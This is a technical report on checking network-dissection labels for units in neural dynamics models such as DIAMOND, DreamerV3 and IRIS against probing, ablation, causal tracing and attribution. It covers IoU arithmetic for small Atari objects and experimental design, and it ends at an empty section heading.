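# Checking network dissection against probing, causal tracing and attribution on the same dynamics model

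## Dynamics models, network dissection and the methods used to check it

A dynamics model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change. Researchers train such networks on recordings of video games, robots or simulated physics, then use them to plan actions or to train other AI systems with less use of the real environment. Network dissection labels a single component of a neural network with a human concept, such as "ball", when the component's activity coincides with that concept. Researchers developed it for image classifiers and later applied it to dynamics models. Probing, unit intervention, causal tracing and attribution can help establish whether such a label is right, and in what sense.

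### Predicting the next state

In the simplest formulation, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) uses, the model is a function $f$ that takes the state $S_t$ of the environment at time $t$ and the action $A_t$, and returns the next state:

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t)$$

In Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the state would include the ball's position and velocity, the paddles' vertical positions and the score. The action moves one paddle. If the environment is partly random, a probability distribution over next states, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, replaces the function.

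A network that learns from video receives only images of the state. One frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading, so visual dynamics models usually take a history of frames and actions as input. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) expresses the task as $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$, where $x$ is a frame and $a$ is an action.

Much of the literature calls these networks "world models", but that term is ambiguous, so this report calls them "dynamics models". *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses "world model" for a model that predicts future observations from past observations and actions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses it for a simplified picture of the world inside a network, which a simple function can extract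 from the activations. The paper adds that a world model in the usual sense need not contain a world model in this second sense.

A rollout is a sequence of predictions in which the model's own outputs or internal state feed the next prediction. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) gave their model five real images and the full list of actions, and it predicted 45 further frames with no more input from the environment. Errors can build up over a rollout. Lu and colleagues ran five dynamics models trained on Pong for 512 steps, all under the same external player, and inspected the results by eye. In one rollout the ball disappeared, in another the player's paddle did, and in a third the ball reversed direction for no reason. They had only one trained copy of each model, so these examples don't establish how often such failures occur.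 They still show why a claim about a "ball unit" needs to specify a time, since a unit may matter for the next frame and have no visible effect twenty frames later, or the other way round.

### Four designs

GameGAN, described in *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), imitates a game from screen recordings and key presses. Its core is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal state at every step, which takes in the current image, the action and random noise. A separate rendering engine draws the next frame from that state. An optional memory module stores scenery so that a corridor looks the same when the player returns. The whole system trains against other networks that learn to tell generated frames from real ones.

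Hafner and colleagues' DreamerV3 also has a recurrent core. An encoder compresses each image $x_t$ into a representation $z_t$, and a sequence model updates the recurrent state, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$. A predictor estimates $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, so a rollout can continue without images. A decoder reconstructs the image from $h_t$ and $z_t$.

*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) introduced IRIS, which predicts frames much as a language model generates text. An autoencoder converts each frame into a small number of discrete tokens, and a transformer, the type of network behind GPT, predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time from the earlier tokens and actions. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined a version that uses 16 tokens per frame in a 4 × 4 grid, so the ball shares a token with whatever else is in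 its part of the screen.

DIAMOND, from Alonso and colleagues, works directly on pixels. It is a diffusion model that generates each new frame by starting from noise and removing it in steps, guided by recent frames and actions. The network that removes the noise is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a narrow bottleneck and expands it again, with shortcut connections between the two halves.

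The position of the convolutional layers matters a good deal for network dissection. In DIAMOND, these layers make the predictions. The other three designs use them mostly to convert images into internal codes and back, while an LSTM, another recurrent network or a transformer computes what happens next. A "ball" label on a unit in the IRIS encoder therefore describes how the model encodes a frame and is only indirect evidence about its dynamics.

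### Units, activation maps and concepts

A convolutional layer applies a set of small filters at every position of its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called an activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern is present. Each filter and its map form a channel, and a unit in a convolutional layer is one channel. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a single neuron, which yields one number per input and so has no map. Maps are often coarser than the image. For example, if a 64 × 64 frame gives an 8 × 8 map, each number in the map corresponds to an 8 × 8 pixel patch, which is larger than the ball in Pong.

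A concept is a human-named property of the environment whose value the researcher knows for every test image. These values are fairly easy to get for Atari games. Zhang took the ball's coordinates from the console's memory, while Lu and colleagues outlined the ball with SAM2, an image-segmentation tool. Concepts such as "moving left" and "the score is 5" have a value but, unlike "ball", no region of their own in the frame, which makes them awkward for any method that compares regions. Lu and colleagues met the same limit in a training technique based on concept regions, which suited the ball but did not extend naturally to the rules of a game.

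### What each method can establish about a ball unit

Suppose that a dynamics model of a Pong-like game has a convolutional unit, number 37, and that someone claims it detects the ball. (Unit 37 and its numbers are invented.)

The claim would come from network dissection, which *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced for image classifiers. Bau's *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* describes it as a way to measure how well units align with concepts that people can interpret. Over many frames, the researcher marks the places where unit 37 is most active and compares them with the places each concept occupies. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If they share 6 pixels and together cover 20, the IoU is 0.3. The unit is labeled "ball" if the ball scores highest and its score passes a threshold. The researcher learns which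 of the available concepts best matches the places where the unit is active. The procedure requires no training and doesn't alter the model's output.

In probing, the researcher freezes the model, records a layer's activations on many frames, and trains a small model, usually a linear one, to predict the ball's position from them. Success on new frames shows that the layer holds information about the ball, but not how much of that information is in unit 37, because a probe normally takes in the entire layer, as *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues do allow for a probe that uses a single neuron's value, which would test unit 37 directly. A high score can also mislead. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) raises the concern that the probe may be flexible enough to fit the ball's position by itself. The position may also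 be easy to extract from the raw pixels, in which case, Li and colleagues argue, finding it in a layer reveals little about what the network has learned.

To find out whether the model depends on unit 37, the researcher has to change the unit and compare predictions. The usual method is ablation, which holds the unit's activation at zero, at its mean or at another fixed value while the rest of the model runs as before. If the ball fades from the predicted frame and the paddles stay put, this gives some support to the label as a description of what the unit does. The researcher can also raise the unit's activation over an empty part of the court. If a second ball appears there, that is strong evidence that the unit has something to do with balls. If ablation leaves the prediction unchanged, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not use unit 37, or it may represent the ball in a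 distributed code, which many units represent together and none represents alone, so that the remaining units can make up for the loss.

In ablation the experimenter picks the replacement value. In causal tracing, also known as activation patching, the replacement is an activation that the model computed on a different input, a distinction that *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) spells out. Take two sequences of frames that differ only in the height of the ball. The researcher runs the model on both and stores the activations, then runs it on the second sequence again with one activation copied in from the first. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines the effect of a layer as the difference between two measurements:

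$$E = m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $m$ is a number computed from the output. Its corrupted value comes from an unpatched run on the second sequence, and its patched value comes from the same run after the layer's activation is replaced with the one from the first, "clean" sequence. The same subtraction works for a single unit. Suppose $m$ is the row in which the predicted ball appears, 20 in the clean run and 40 in the corrupted one. If copying unit 37's clean activation moves the ball from row 40 to row 35, the effect is −5, a quarter of the −20 needed to restore the clean prediction. Copying in this direction tests whether a component is enough to restore the prediction. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. A researcher can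 repeat the swap across units, layers and time steps to locate the route by which the ball's height reaches the output. In a dynamics model, that route may run through several predicted frames.

Attribution scores each pixel or internal activation by its contribution to one chosen output, such as the brightness of the predicted ball. Gradient-based versions calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation, so one backward pass through the network scores every unit. A high score for unit 37 on the ball's pixels and a low one on the paddles' pixels would fit the unit's label. Attribution is faster than causal tracing. Tracing 1,000 units one by one takes 1,000 extra forward passes for each pair of inputs, whereas attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same effect, takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *RelP* (2025).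 But attribution scores can be unreliable. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance* warns of false negatives, which are components that matter but score low. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that some saliency maps highlight input features to which the model is insensitive, and that attribution methods can disagree substantially on the same input.

Papers define "attribution" differently. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* counts ablation as a family of attribution because it also measures how important components are. Limiting "attribution" to scores that don't require replacing activations keeps it separate from ablation.

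### Liu's thesis and the case for a second method

*Understanding Vision-based Dynamics Models* (Liu, 2021) applied network dissection to dynamics models. Cynthia Liu wrote it as a Master of Engineering thesis at MIT under Antonio Torralba, who also supervised Bau's thesis and co-authored the GameGAN paper. Her starting point was that models such as GameGAN worked well, but researchers understood very little about how. She inspected individual neurons in the convolutional layers of vision-based dynamics models and modified their outputs to study the effect on the representation. She also extended the framework, in theory, to fully connected layers. Neurons in these layers are an obstacle for network dissection because they have no activation map, and so no region whose overlap with a concept can be measured. Much of what a recurrent dynamics model carries from one step to the next is in vectors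 that also lack such a map.

Liu already went beyond dissection alone by modifying neurons as well as labelling them, and there is good reason to do so, because a label only records a match between activations and a concept. The match does not establish how the model predicts, though readers tend to take "unit 37 is a ball detector" that way. Later layers might ignore the unit, or it might respond to any small bright shape, of which the ball happens to be the most common. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes the general objection that dissection does not reveal whether a unit plays the functional role of its concept, and therefore does not reveal whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles that concept.

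The match between a unit and its label can also be loose. The same work criticises the original IoU threshold of 0.04, at which a unit can receive a label even though 96% of the combined area lies outside the overlap. *Network Dissection* reports that changing the threshold changes the number of units that count as detectors but not its qualitative conclusions. This is somewhat reassuring for comparisons between whole networks, but less so for the label of an individual unit.

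Dynamics models pose a difficulty that image classifiers do not. The ball is normally visible in the most recent input frame and moves only a little between frames. A unit that merely registers the ball's current position will therefore overlap well with the ball, even if it contributes nothing to predicting where the ball goes next. Dissection on single frames can hardly distinguish such a unit from one that does contribute to the prediction.

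The choice of a second method to check network dissection matters because the methods measure different things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists "the model uses this property" among the conclusions a probe cannot support. In a language-model experiment on sentiment, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores for 116 internal features. Two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, an attribution method from game theory, but the probe's scores correlated with none of the three. It is unknown whether features of a dynamics model would behave the same way.

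The obvious remedy is to run all of these methods on one dynamics model and compare the results unit by unit. Repeated searches of arXiv turned up no study that combines network dissection with probing, unit intervention, causal tracing and attribution. Zhang comes fairly close, using probes, edits along the directions the probes found, and ablation of image tokens, but does not label units or use gradient attribution. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) patch activations and test probe-based edits on DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM, and follow the effects through rollouts. *Reading the Room* (2026) pairs a probe with edits to the recurrent state of a small DreamerV3. A full comparison may still exist somewhere less visible. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), for instance, cites a 2025 workshop paper on functional circuits in DreamerV3,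 and theses like Liu's are easy to miss in such searches.

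## Turning a unit's label into predictions that other methods can test

To compare several methods on one model, a researcher needs a claim that each of them could contradict. "Unit 37 is a ball detector" is too vague for this, because it could mean any of the following:

1. Unit 37 is active where the ball is and inactive elsewhere (selectivity). Network dissection tests this.
2. The activations of unit 37's layer contain enough information to work out the ball's position (readability). A probe tests this.
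3. Unit 37 carries information about the ball that the other units in its layer lack (added information). A pair of probes tests this, one with access to unit 37 and one without.
4. Changing unit 37 changes the predicted ball and little else (specific effect). Ablation and causal tracing test this, and attribution gives a quick estimate.
5. The change persists while the model continues the rollout with no further editing (lasting effect). Ablation and causal tracing test this too, provided the researcher measures the later frames.

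Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the exact quantity they want to know before they choose a method. They annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. Few papers stated their target quantity, so the annotators had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

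Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) split labels in this way in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, which tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from those with the highest-rated explanations. The neurons responded to 64% of the texts that fitted their explanation, and only 50% of the texts that activated a neuron fitted its explanation. In a separate test of causal effect, the researchers copied activations between prompts. On most tasks, neurons picked by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly picked ones.

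### Testing the five claims

A unit selective for balls responds to balls and not to other things. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how easily a score can test only one of these conditions. Its example is a unit that is active on pictures of dogs and cats. If a researcher looks only at the pictures that activate the unit, "animal" gets a perfect score as a label, because all of them show animals. "Dog" also gets a perfect score if the researcher looks only at pictures that fit the label. IoU accounts for both kinds of error and gives 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal". Of the 18 scores examined, only five passed the paper's checks, including IoU and correlation. Browsing the frames that activate unit 37 most strongly, a common way to confirm a label, can't distinguish a ball detector from a detector of moving objects.

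Readability is a claim about the whole layer, so it says little about unit 37. The formal version of added information comes from *Conditional probing* (2021), which measures what a representation contributes beyond a baseline. Here the baseline $B$ is every other unit in the layer, $u$ is unit 37 and $Y$ is the ball's position, divided into bins:

$$I(u \to Y \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, u)$$

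$H$ is the uncertainty about the ball that remains after a probe has used the listed inputs, and the probe's cross-entropy loss estimates it. One probe receives the other units plus zeros in place of unit 37, and the other receives the real values of both. If the loss is 0.50 without unit 37 and 0.48 with it, the unit adds 0.02. The difference in score between a probe trained on unit 37 alone and one trained on the remaining units would not show whether unit 37 adds anything, because the second probe would almost certainly score better either way.

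To show that an effect is specific, the researcher has to measure what should stay the same as well as what should change. If ablating unit 37 moves the predicted ball by six pixels and both paddles by five, the unit affects the prediction, but "ball" is a poor label for it. Liu and Chen (2026) ran this kind of test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. Their recurrent model predicts the motion of two colliding objects from numbers rather than images. They edited its internal state once to alter one object's velocity, then ran it for 12 steps. They compared the result with those of an edit that changes nothing, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Velocity edits passed, but edits to an object's position in the same model failed the specificity checks.

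An edit's immediate effect poorly predicts its lasting effect. In one example, Yao and colleagues raised STORM's accuracy on the terrain of the platform game CoinRun from 72.2% to 96.4% by copying in activations computed from the real frame. Eight steps later the accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit, so about a third of the gain remained. The effect grew when they made the same kind of edit to DIAMOND in Cartpole, a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart. The average gain was 6.0 percentage points in the edited frame and 9.0 over the next eight.

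### Predictions under four hypotheses

Suppose dissection has given unit 37 the label "ball". There are at least four possible explanations. The unit may be a real ball detector that later layers use. It may belong to a redundant group whose members can replace one another. It may respond to a correlate of the ball, such as any small bright shape. Or it may carry information about the ball that a probe can read but the model does not use. The table gives the expected result of each test if only one of these explanations is true.

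| Test | Used detector | Member of a redundant group | Correlate of the ball | Readable but unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissection on ordinary frames | High IoU | High IoU | High IoU | High IoU |
| Dissection on frames with other small bright shapes | High IoU | High IoU | Lower IoU | High IoU |
| Probe on the whole layer | Succeeds | Succeeds | May succeed through other units | Succeeds |
| Gain from adding unit 37 to a probe on the other units | Clear | Little or none | Usually small | Anywhere from none to clear |
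| Ablation of unit 37 | Ball fades or moves, the rest stays | Little or no change | Other small shapes change too | No change |
| Ablation of unit 37 and similar units together | Ball fades or moves | Ball fades or moves | Other small shapes change too | No change |
| Causal tracing of the ball's height | Ball moves towards its clean position | Small shift for one unit, larger for the group | Similar shift for other small shapes | No shift |
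| Attribution to the predicted ball | High | Thinly spread over the group, or near zero | High for other small shapes too | Near zero |

Lasting effect has no row because a real detector could pass or fail, depending on how the model carries information from frame to frame.

Ablating unit 37 alone cannot show whether the unit is redundant or unused. If ten units contribute equally to the ball's position and later layers add up their contributions, removing one produces only a tenth of the full effect, which may be too small to notice. If later layers need only one of the ten, removing any single unit has no effect. Ablating all ten together resolves the question, but only if the researcher also ablates random groups of the same size for comparison, since removing enough units will spoil almost any prediction.

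Researchers have observed the pattern in the "readable but unused" column, though in an image classifier. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and keeps a list of activations, called a token, for each patch, to count squares and rectangles. In the final layers, probes on the tokens of individual objects recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those tokens with ones from an image with a different count did not change the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar pattern for truthful and deceptive answers, where many of the features a probe relied on did not drive the model's behaviour.

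Huang and Chang also found the reverse, which fits none of the four columns. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from object tokens, but copying those tokens could change the predicted count. Interventions are therefore worth running even when a probe fails. Huang and Chang used one trained network and 20 pairs of simple synthetic images, so it is unclear how common either pattern is in dynamics models.

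### Choices to fix before running any method

A researcher who chooses the layer, frames or threshold after seeing the results can often find a combination for which the methods agree. Liu and Chen guarded against this by preregistering the edit sizes they would try and the criteria for success.

Every method should use the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained weights. Units are numbered arbitrarily, so unit 37 in a second training run will usually be unrelated to unit 37 in the first. Replicating a result therefore means repeating the whole procedure on a new checkpoint, including the search for a ball unit. Liu and Chen required success on two of three freshly trained checkpoints.

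The prediction needs to specify both the layer and the denoising run. Yao and colleagues' version of DIAMOND runs its denoising network three times per frame, so each unit has three activation maps for every predicted frame. A researcher who dissects the map from the last run but ablates the unit in the first is testing two different things.

The ball's position should come from the simulator wherever possible. For an Atari game, the probes can use the coordinates in the console's memory directly, and those coordinates and the ball's known size give the region that dissection needs. With a single source, labelling errors can't cause the methods to disagree. Predicted frames require a detector, however, because the ball in them exists only in the model's output. Yao and colleagues planned to use Breakout, the Atari game in which a ball knocks out bricks, but their detector found a ball in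 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's, so they replaced the game with CoinRun. It is better to discover this problem before running any interventions, since a researcher could otherwise mistake a missing ball for the effect of an ablation.

The output measure should match the claim. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along the direction a probe had found for the ball and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The change grew with the size of the shift. This is evidence that the direction affects the predictions, but the measure can't distinguish a moving ball from a fading paddle. For the claim about unit 37, a better measure would be the ball's predicted row and column, along with the paddles' positions and the error in the rest of the image.

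The researcher also needs to decide how many units to test and report the results for all of them. Testing 512 units against ten concepts produces 5,120 scores. If 1% of scores pass the threshold by chance, about 51 labels will be spurious. The plan should also state how strongly a unit must activate to count as active, what IoU it needs to be given a label, and how far the ball must move for an intervention to count as having an effect.

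### Separate episodes for selection and evaluation

Oikarinen and colleagues recommend evaluating a label on different data from the data that produced it. For video, using different frames is not enough, because neighbouring frames can be nearly identical. In Pong, the ball moves only a few pixels between them. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of frames to training, about 96% of test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, so a probe can score well by memorising those neighbours. Zhang used five-fold cross-validation on 10,000 frames per game, but does not say whether each episode was kept within a single fold.

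The remedy is to divide the data by episode. Researchers use one set of episodes to choose the label, fit the probes and pick the group of similar units. They use a second set to tune anything adjustable, such as the strength of an edit, and a third, which no earlier step has used, to compute the reported score for every method. The episodes should also come from different players, because a skilled player keeps the paddle level with the ball, which creates correlations that a probe can use.

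Yao and colleagues followed this kind of plan with ten methods of editing activations, three models and three tasks. Of the 90 combinations, 68 did worse on the test episodes than on the validation episodes. Of the 90, 25 improved predictions in validation but harmed them in testing, so validation results alone would have been misleading. Each method was fitted on only 8 to 18 episodes or game levels, so scarce data may explain part of the drop.

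Separate episodes also matter when counting evidence, because a thousand frames from ten episodes are closer to ten independent observations than to a thousand. Yao and colleagues averaged results within each episode before averaging across episodes and resampled whole episodes to calculate confidence intervals.

### Disagreements that come from the set-up

Methods can appear to disagree about a unit because the researcher applied them to different layers, frames or outputs. In Zhang's results for DIAMOND on Breakout, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an $R^2$ of 0.81 at the bottleneck and −0.27 at a later decoder stage. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. At that decoder stage, a small neural network used as a probe scored 0.91. A researcher who dissected the decoder and then ran only a linear probe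 there would think the probe had contradicted the label, when the information was present in a form that a linear probe could not extract.

The choice of frames can have a similar effect. Suppose unit 37 matters only when the ball bounces, which happens in 5% of frames, and ablating it shifts the ball's predicted position by ten pixels in those frames. The average shift over all frames is then half a pixel. Someone who ablated the unit on all frames would call it unused, while someone who traced its effect on bounces would call it important.

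Methods can also disagree because they measure different outputs. Attribution to the ball's brightness may give unit 37 a high score while ablation leaves the ball's row unchanged, because the unit affects how the ball looks but not where it goes. A disagreement needs a deeper explanation only if it remains when the methods use the same layers, frames and outputs.

### WorldModelLens

Matching the set-up is partly a software problem, because researchers have usually written new code for each architecture. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, June 2026) presents WorldModelLens, an open-source library that gives different dynamics models a common interface. Each model has an adapter with four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state by one step, provide an initial state and draw a sample from the model's internal representation. The adapter also lists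 the model's optional parts, such as an image decoder or a reward predictor, so that an analysis can skip any that are missing.

On top of the adapter, the library attaches hooks, which are named points where a researcher can record or overwrite an activation at a chosen time step. It can also replay a recorded sequence with an edit in place and follow the model's predictions from there. The same probing or patching code then works on both DreamerV3 and IRIS. The paper's nine adapters do not include DIAMOND or GameGAN. Its list of analyses covers probing, ablation, patching and gradient attribution, but a researcher would have to add network dissection.

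The library scores a patch by the share of the clean result that it restores. A patch on unit 37 that moves the ball a quarter of the way to its clean row scores 0.25. But the library clips the score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that pushes the ball the wrong way scores 0, the same as one that does nothing. The unclipped score is more useful for checking a label.

A common interface does not make the activations comparable. Yao and colleagues had to edit a block of convolutional activations in DIAMOND, but scores for discrete codes in DreamerV3 and STORM, and the three models used 4, 64 and 8 real frames of history, respectively. An edit could have a larger effect in one model just because it was made at a more influential point. Some models, such as I-JEPA, have no decoder, so they produce no picture in which to measure a ball. Some of the library's adapters re-implement an architecture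 without loading the published weights, so they can't be used to check a label found in those weights.

Challagundla and colleagues found that attaching inactive hooks to I-JEPA raised the time per step from 202.5 to 227.4 milliseconds, or about 12%, though they describe these figures as provisional and do not specify the hardware. A comparison also requires recording activations. Recording all of them took 1,360 milliseconds per step, so 10,000 steps would take nearly four hours, compared with 34 minutes without hooks. Recording only the layer under test should take less time.

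I-JEPA is also the only model on which they demonstrated the full set of analyses. Using the same hooks, they ranked image patches by gradient attribution and by attention, the weight the network gives each patch. The two rankings showed no statistically detectable correlation in three of the four layers tested.

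## Running network dissection on a dynamics model

To dissect a layer, a researcher treats each unit as a rough detector for one kind of object and measures how closely the unit's outlines match those objects. The method's original settings come from work on photographs, and some of them fail badly on small game frames.

### The algorithm

The version in *Network Dissection* needs a set of test images and, for each image $x$ and concept $c$, a mask $L_c(x)$ that marks the pixels where the concept appears. For a unit $k$, the steps are:

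1. Run the network on every image and store the unit's activation map, $A_k(x)$.
2. Pool the values from all positions in all images and find the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% exceed, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring points. Call the result $S_k(x)$.
4. Keep the region $M_k(x)$ where $S_k(x) \ge T_k$.
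5. Compare this region with the mask of every concept and compute the IoU.
6. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided that the score exceeds 0.04.

The score is

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where the bars count pixels. Each unit needs its own threshold because one unit's activations may range from 0 to 2 and another's from 0 to 200. The sums run over the dataset before the division, so activity in images that lack the concept lowers the score. An average of per-image scores would behave differently.

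The masks in the 2017 work came from Broden, a collection of photographs in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials. It covers 1,197 concepts. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) raised the share of active positions from 0.5% to 1% and took the masks from a segmentation network that recognises 1,825 concepts. IoU scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. The 2020 work gave every unit its best-matching label but left units with an IoU below 0.04 out of its summary.

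A segmentation network can outline objects in images that no person has annotated, including images generated by a model. But the one that Bau and colleagues used had a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects, so part of any mismatch between a unit and a mask may come from errors in the mask. For real game frames, using the simulator's coordinates avoids this problem.

### Findings from scene classifiers

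Researchers first applied the method mainly to networks that sort photographs into scenes, such as "kitchen" or "airfield". In AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Bau counted 72 distinct concepts among the fifth layer's 256 units, including 32 objects and 25 textures. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a deeper network, Bau and colleagues matched units to 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

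One of these VGG-16 units matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although the training labels named only scenes. A simple threshold on the unit's peak activation then distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different dataset with 85.6% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%). A unit can evidently detect an object well but outline it poorly. Some units outline objects much better. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) reports bus and airplane detectors with an IoU above 0.25.

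*Network Dissection* also compared its labels with human judgement. Raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a label described most of them. They approved 37% of the labels in AlexNet's first layer and 71% in its fifth, compared with 82% and 91% for labels that people had written. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by type of concept, raters approved 75% of the fifth layer's object labels but only 39% of its texture labels. Because the raters saw only highly active regions, they could not notice a label that was too broad.

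The most useful experiment for checking unit labels tested whether single units match human concepts better than random mixtures of units do. The researchers rotated the fifth layer's representation, which replaces its 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them and loses no information. The number of distinct concepts matched fell by about 80%. Zhou and colleagues then retrained the later layers of a similar network on rotated activations and reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without the rotation, so the network could do its task about as well from the mixtures.

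The rotation control also works on a dynamics model. If a rotated layer yields as many "ball" labels as the original, there is little reason to single out unit 37. A drop in the number of labels after rotation supports analyzing single units, though the model may also spread information about the ball over many others.

The number of object units in a dynamics model is hard to predict. Dynamics models learn without human labels, and versions of AlexNet trained that way, for instance by putting video frames in order, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. But *Network Dissection* shows a unit that responds to people in a network trained to generate video, and Bau and colleagues found 19 object units and 41 part units in one layer of an image generator. The training method also matters, as batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly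 reduced the number of concepts in AlexNet.

### The arithmetic for a small ball

Suppose a researcher runs the invented Pong-like model on 1,000 frames of 64 × 64 pixels, which gives 4,096,000 positions, and that unit 37's map is as large as the frame. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The top 0.5% is 20,480 positions. A 4 × 4 ball that is visible in every frame covers 16,000. If the two regions share 10,000 positions,

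$$\text{IoU} = \frac{10{,}000}{20{,}480 + 16{,}000 - 10{,}000} = 0.38$$

This is a high score. If the active positions were scattered at random, they would share about 80 positions with the ball, giving an IoU of 0.002. The cut-off of 0.04 is much lower than this score. A unit needs only 1,404 shared positions to pass it, so it could get the label "ball" with 93% of its active region outside the ball.

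The score cannot reach 1 in this example, because the threshold makes the unit mark 20,480 positions and the ball fills only 16,000. A perfect detector scores 16,000 / 20,480, or 0.78. For a 2 × 2 ball the limit is 0.195. A 4 × 4 bonus item that appears in only 50 frames covers 800 positions, so its limit is 0.039, which is too low for any unit to get that label, however well it detects the item.

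In general, if a unit marks a share $q$ of all positions and a concept covers a share $r$, the highest possible score is

$$\text{IoU}_{\max} = \frac{\min(q, r)}{\max(q, r)}$$

With $q$ at 0.5%, the 0.04 cut-off excludes every concept that covers less than 0.02% or more than 12.5% of all positions. The upper limit excludes the background of the court. A label may therefore be missing because of these settings rather than because of the model.

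Coarse maps lower the limit further. An 8 × 8 map has 64,000 cells over 1,000 frames, and only 320 of those cells can be in the top 0.5%. Even a perfect ball unit can therefore mark the ball in at most 320 of the 1,000 frames. The table gives the limits at both published thresholds. For the coarse maps, it assumes that each active cell fills its whole block of pixels and that the ball fits inside one block. Bilinear interpolation would change these figures somewhat.

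| Concept and size of the unit's map | Highest IoU, top 0.5% | Highest IoU, top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 ball in every frame, 64 × 64 map | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 2 × 2 ball in every frame, 64 × 64 map | 0.195 | 0.098 |
| 4 × 4 item in 50 frames, 64 × 64 map | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| 4 × 4 ball in every frame, 8 × 8 map | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 4 × 4 ball in every frame, 4 × 4 map | 0.036 | 0.047 |

The last row applies to the version of IRIS that Zhang examined, if a researcher arranges a unit's values for the 16 tokens of a frame as a 4 × 4 map. At the original settings, a unit that detected the ball perfectly would get no label. The 1% threshold helps with coarse maps but halves the limit for small objects on fine maps, so neither setting suits every layer.

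The original method computes the IoU sums only over images with at least one labelled concept from the same category, because some Broden images have no labels for, say, textures. This can change the result for rare objects. If the bonus item shares the category "object" with the ball, all 1,000 frames count and the limit stays at 0.039. If it has its own category, only its 50 frames count. If the unit's 19,680 surplus positions are spread evenly over all frames, about 984 of them fall in those 50, and the IoU rises to 0.45. This improvement is artificial because the score leaves out false alarms in the other 950 frames. Game frames have complete labels, so it is better to include every frame.

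A more principled remedy is to choose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and concept. *GAN Dissection* (2018) picks the threshold that maximises $I/H$, where $I$ is the mutual information between the unit's thresholded map and the concept's mask, and $H$ is their joint entropy. The ratio is 1 when the two regions coincide. For the bonus item, the best threshold for a perfect unit would mark only the item's 800 positions, so the IoU could reach 1. Fitting a threshold to each pair makes overfitting easier, so *GAN Dissection* chooses the thresholds on a separate validation set.

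For a coarse map, the researcher can also shrink the mask to the size of the map and count a cell as "ball" if it contains any part of the ball. The IoU then measures whether the unit picks the right cell, which is all that such a map can show. This works only with a looser threshold, because on an 8 × 8 map the top 0.5% would still include only 320 cells, while at least 1,000 cells contain the ball.

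### Which frame to compare with

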